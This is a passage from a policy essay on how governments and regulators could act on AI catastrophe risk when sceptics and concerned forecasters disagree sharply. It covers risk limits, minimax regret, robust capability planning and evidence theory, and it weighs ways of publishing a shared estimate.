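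Suppose two governments hold these views and consider a treaty that would stop both from training larger systems if evaluators made that finding. If a stop would cost the sceptical government $100 billion, its expected cost of signing is only $1 billion, because it thinks there is a 1% chance of a stop. The worried government thinks the chance is one in four. Both can favour the treaty without changing their estimates.

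AI developers have adopted similar rules, known as if-then commitments. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such rules settle who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when. But the parties can still disagree about where a threshold lies or whether an AI system has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues also report that Anthropic now makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. A government that signed because it thought the finding improbable would be similarly tempted to add conditions once the finding arrived.

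### Separating facts from values

Technical arguments can hide what people want. Sarewitz cites surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they wouldn't buy genetically modified food even if it were safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper. A better estimate of the health risk could not have answered their objection. Similarly, some opponents of superintelligence might object to giving machines control even if there were no chance of catastrophe. A shared method could let them say so directly, which would give them less reason to raise their probability of disaster.

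Sarewitz wants politicians to settle the dispute over values before they turn to science. That would not be enough for AI, because two people with the same values can still want opposite policies if one puts the risk at 0.12% and the other at 20%.

The acceptable level of risk also depends partly on facts about the alternatives. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the possible errors in deciding on a treaty to halt the most advanced AI. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction, while wrongly signing could deprive a country of economic, scientific and medical benefits and leave it behind any country that stayed out or cheated. The size of these losses is mostly a factual question, although weighing them against each other depends on values.

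### How the limit decides whether people agree

Whether 0.12% and 20% lead to different decisions depends on where the limit lies. Both figures come from 2023 and cover the period to 2100, about 77 years. If the yearly chance is constant, a total probability P implies a yearly chance of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/77)

This gives about 1.6 in 100,000 for the sceptics and 2.9 in 1,000 for the concerned group.

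| Yearly limit | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Above | Above |
| 1 in 100,000 | Above | Above |
| 1 in 10,000 | Below | Above |
| 1 in 100 | Below | Below |

The two medians fall on opposite sides of a limit only if it is between 1.6 in 100,000 and 2.9 in 1,000. For any other limit, closing the gap between them wouldn't change what either side thinks should happen. One limit in the table has a real counterpart. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The sceptics' median would be just high enough to be included, although that rule determines which risks officials assess, not which ones they should tolerate.

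A doctoral student who models AI risk, commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter, recommends deciding on the thresholds first, since people care about these probabilities mainly for the decisions that depend on them. This works best if the parties choose a threshold before they know which side of it they are on, because after that a negotiator can get the desired verdict by arguing for a different threshold.

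Medians can also hide dissent. Both medians exceed a limit of 1 in a million a year, which corresponds to about 0.0077% by 2100, but the least worried sceptic ended the project at 0.0001%, well below that limit.

The constant yearly chance is also an assumption. Suppose a sceptic thinks that nearly all of the 0.12% belongs to the decade after powerful AI arrives. The risk would then be about 1.2 in 10,000 a year in that decade, above the limit of 1 in 10,000, and close to zero in all other years. Someone in the concerned group who expects the danger in the 2040s would put this year's risk far below 2.9 in 1,000. A yearly limit makes sense for a chemical plant that operates in much the same way each year, but for AI it may be better to set a limit for the whole period or for each new generation of systems.

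### Policies that suit the whole range

Governments can often act without agreeing on the risk if the action is cheap enough. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of damage and a safety measure would halve its probability. If the measure costs one unit a year, it is worth buying only if the yearly risk is above 1 in 5,000, so only the concerned group would buy it. If it costs a hundredth of a unit a year, the break-even risk is 1 in 500,000, and both the concerned group and the sceptics should buy it.

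For more expensive choices, a government can compare each policy's *regret*, which is how much worse the policy turns out than the best available one would have. The table uses invented costs.

| Policy | Cost if the sceptics are right | Cost if the concerned group is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguards | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Audits and emergency shutdown powers | 5 | 70 | 10 |
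| Halt development | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Halting development has the best worst case, because its loss never exceeds 60. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* warns that choosing by the worst case alone is often too conservative. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is audits and shutdown powers.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policy. The researchers built 100 model structures from the published literature and found the best policy for each. They then tested all 100 policies across a range of possible futures and ranked them by their largest regret. Accounting for disagreement between the models favoured faster emissions cuts, so a robust policy need not be a mild compromise.

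Regret doesn't depend on how probable each side's view is, so nobody has to accept anyone else's prior. But people can still argue about which possibilities to include and how bad each outcome would be. If the concerned group's scenario would bring losses of 1,000 without safeguards and 500 with audits, halting development has the smallest maximum regret, even if that group has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related worry in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They compare cost-benefit calculations that treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

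Mengesha and colleagues tried a version of robust planning that requires no probabilities. They drew up 28 scenarios covering loss of control, AI-aided attacks and the concentration of power, and listed 65 abilities a government might need. For each scenario and ability, they asked whether the ability would help, whether it would cause harm elsewhere and whether anything could replace it. They then ranked the abilities under several decision rules, such as avoiding harmful side effects or preparing only for the worst cases.

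Most rules ranked the abilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that result holds, a government could start by deciding which institution will lead in each kind of crisis, at little cost, before settling how likely any of the crises are. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed AI system ranked first with 32%.

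In this small pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, with at most two ratings each, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative. They also concede that the ratings reflect the raters' priors and that the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the abilities. In an American planning exercise, for example, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities.

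People with opposed views of AI have also found policies they can both support. In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world gradually, wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his coauthors on the scenario AI 2027, who expect a radical transformation within a decade. Kokotajlo had estimated a 65% chance of the catastrophe Carlsmith describes. According to a summary of the essay, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, the two groups agreed on transparency from developers, independent audits, government capacity to track AI, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself.

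That agreement leaves out the most burdensome measures, because Narayanan and Kapoor have rejected restrictions on AI development that someone who expects a catastrophe might consider essential. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also argues against giving some risks lower priority by labelling them speculative. If a government adopts only measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, it is in effect using the sceptics' estimate to decide on every burdensome measure.

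### Reporting ignorance separately

A single probability doesn't show whether an assessor has strong evidence of safety or hardly any evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes using evidence theory, an existing branch of mathematics, to report evidence of safety separately from a lack of evidence.

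He explains it with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its *plausibility* is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. The gap between the two comes from your ignorance of those three sides. If you had to state a probability, you might say 1/3, the proportion of stars on the sides you have seen.

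An assessor of AI risk would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N). He shows that the adversarial collaboration's starting medians, 0.1% and 25%, are compatible with the same belief:

| | Sceptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
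| Certainty of no catastrophe | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

On these figures, the two would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how much is known against it. Knowing this, they could look for evidence of safety instead of repeating arguments about danger. But the numbers are hypothetical, and Lohn thinks the two groups' beliefs would also differ in practice because they start from different assumptions.

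When the dispute is over priors, the disagreement again moves. The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but belief is identical and plausibility differs only by a factor of two. The disagreement is now in the certainty of no catastrophe, where the figures differ by a factor of 333.

Anyone who needs a probability also has to bring priors back in. Lohn assumes in his formula that the unknown part would divide in the same proportion as the known part. He describes this as treating ignorance in effect like a uniform prior, but that phrase could also mean dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. That would give about 25% for the sceptic and 50% for the concerned person.

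Suppose the limit on the total risk is 0.1%. Both people's belief is below the limit and their plausibility is far above it, so they could agree that the evidence doesn't show whether the risk exceeds it. A government would then have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Development would continue if regulators had to demonstrate danger, because belief is below the limit, but it would stop if developers had to demonstrate safety, because plausibility is above it.

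High plausibility can't settle that choice, because it may mean only that nobody knows much. Someone with no information about whether aliens will land next year would have to call a landing almost completely plausible. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

The rules for combining experts' estimates cause further trouble. Suppose two independent experts report 15% and 20% certainty of catastrophe. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign it to no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule. Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming. The most useful part of his proposal may be its simplest step, asking every assessor how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe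 and how strong it is against one.

### What a shared method could publish

A shared method could publish one agreed number, a range with each assessor's inputs, or only a verdict against a limit.

| Output | What readers learn | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed number | How the combined estimate compares with a limit or another risk | How far assessors differ and how much the combining rule matters |
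| A range with inputs | Which steps divide the assessors and which changes would alter a verdict | Which assessors deserve more trust, and reasons that don't fit the model |
| A verdict against a limit | Whether the risk counts as acceptable | How close the call was and why the limit is where it is |

A single number is the easiest result to use, but also the easiest to misread. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, or 1.4 in 1,000 a year under the constant-risk assumption. Their geometric mean is about 1.5%, or 0.2 in 1,000 a year. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the arithmetic mean would be over the limit and the geometric mean under it, and readers who saw only the result wouldn't know that it depended on the choice of average.

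The number can also look better founded than it is. In 1985, American seismologists gave a 95% probability that a moderate earthquake would strike the Parkfield section of the San Andreas fault by 1993. Sarewitz reports that it had not happened by the end of 2003, and that researchers later attributed the failed prediction to an incomplete understanding of the fault. Readers may also not know what to do with a number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

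A range with inputs is the most informative of the three. Other people can replace a value they reject and see whether the verdict changes. But the range also lets politicians choose whichever end suits them, and the inputs give opponents every assumption to attack. The first problem already exists, since anyone can quote Ball or Tegmark. The second is a real drawback, but researchers need to see the same assumptions to find mistakes.

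A regulator ultimately needs a verdict, but agreement on one can be more fragile than it looks. At a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, both groups' medians are too high, but the concerned group's is about 290 times the limit and the sceptics' is only 1.6 times. A little reassuring evidence could bring the sceptics' median below the limit. The shared verdict on the ammonia plant also depended on how far its risk was from the limit.

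An organisation that must publish a verdict could print the range and inputs beside it and show the result for several limits, as in the table of yearly limits above. Readers could then see whether the assessors disagree about the risk, about how much risk is acceptable, or both.
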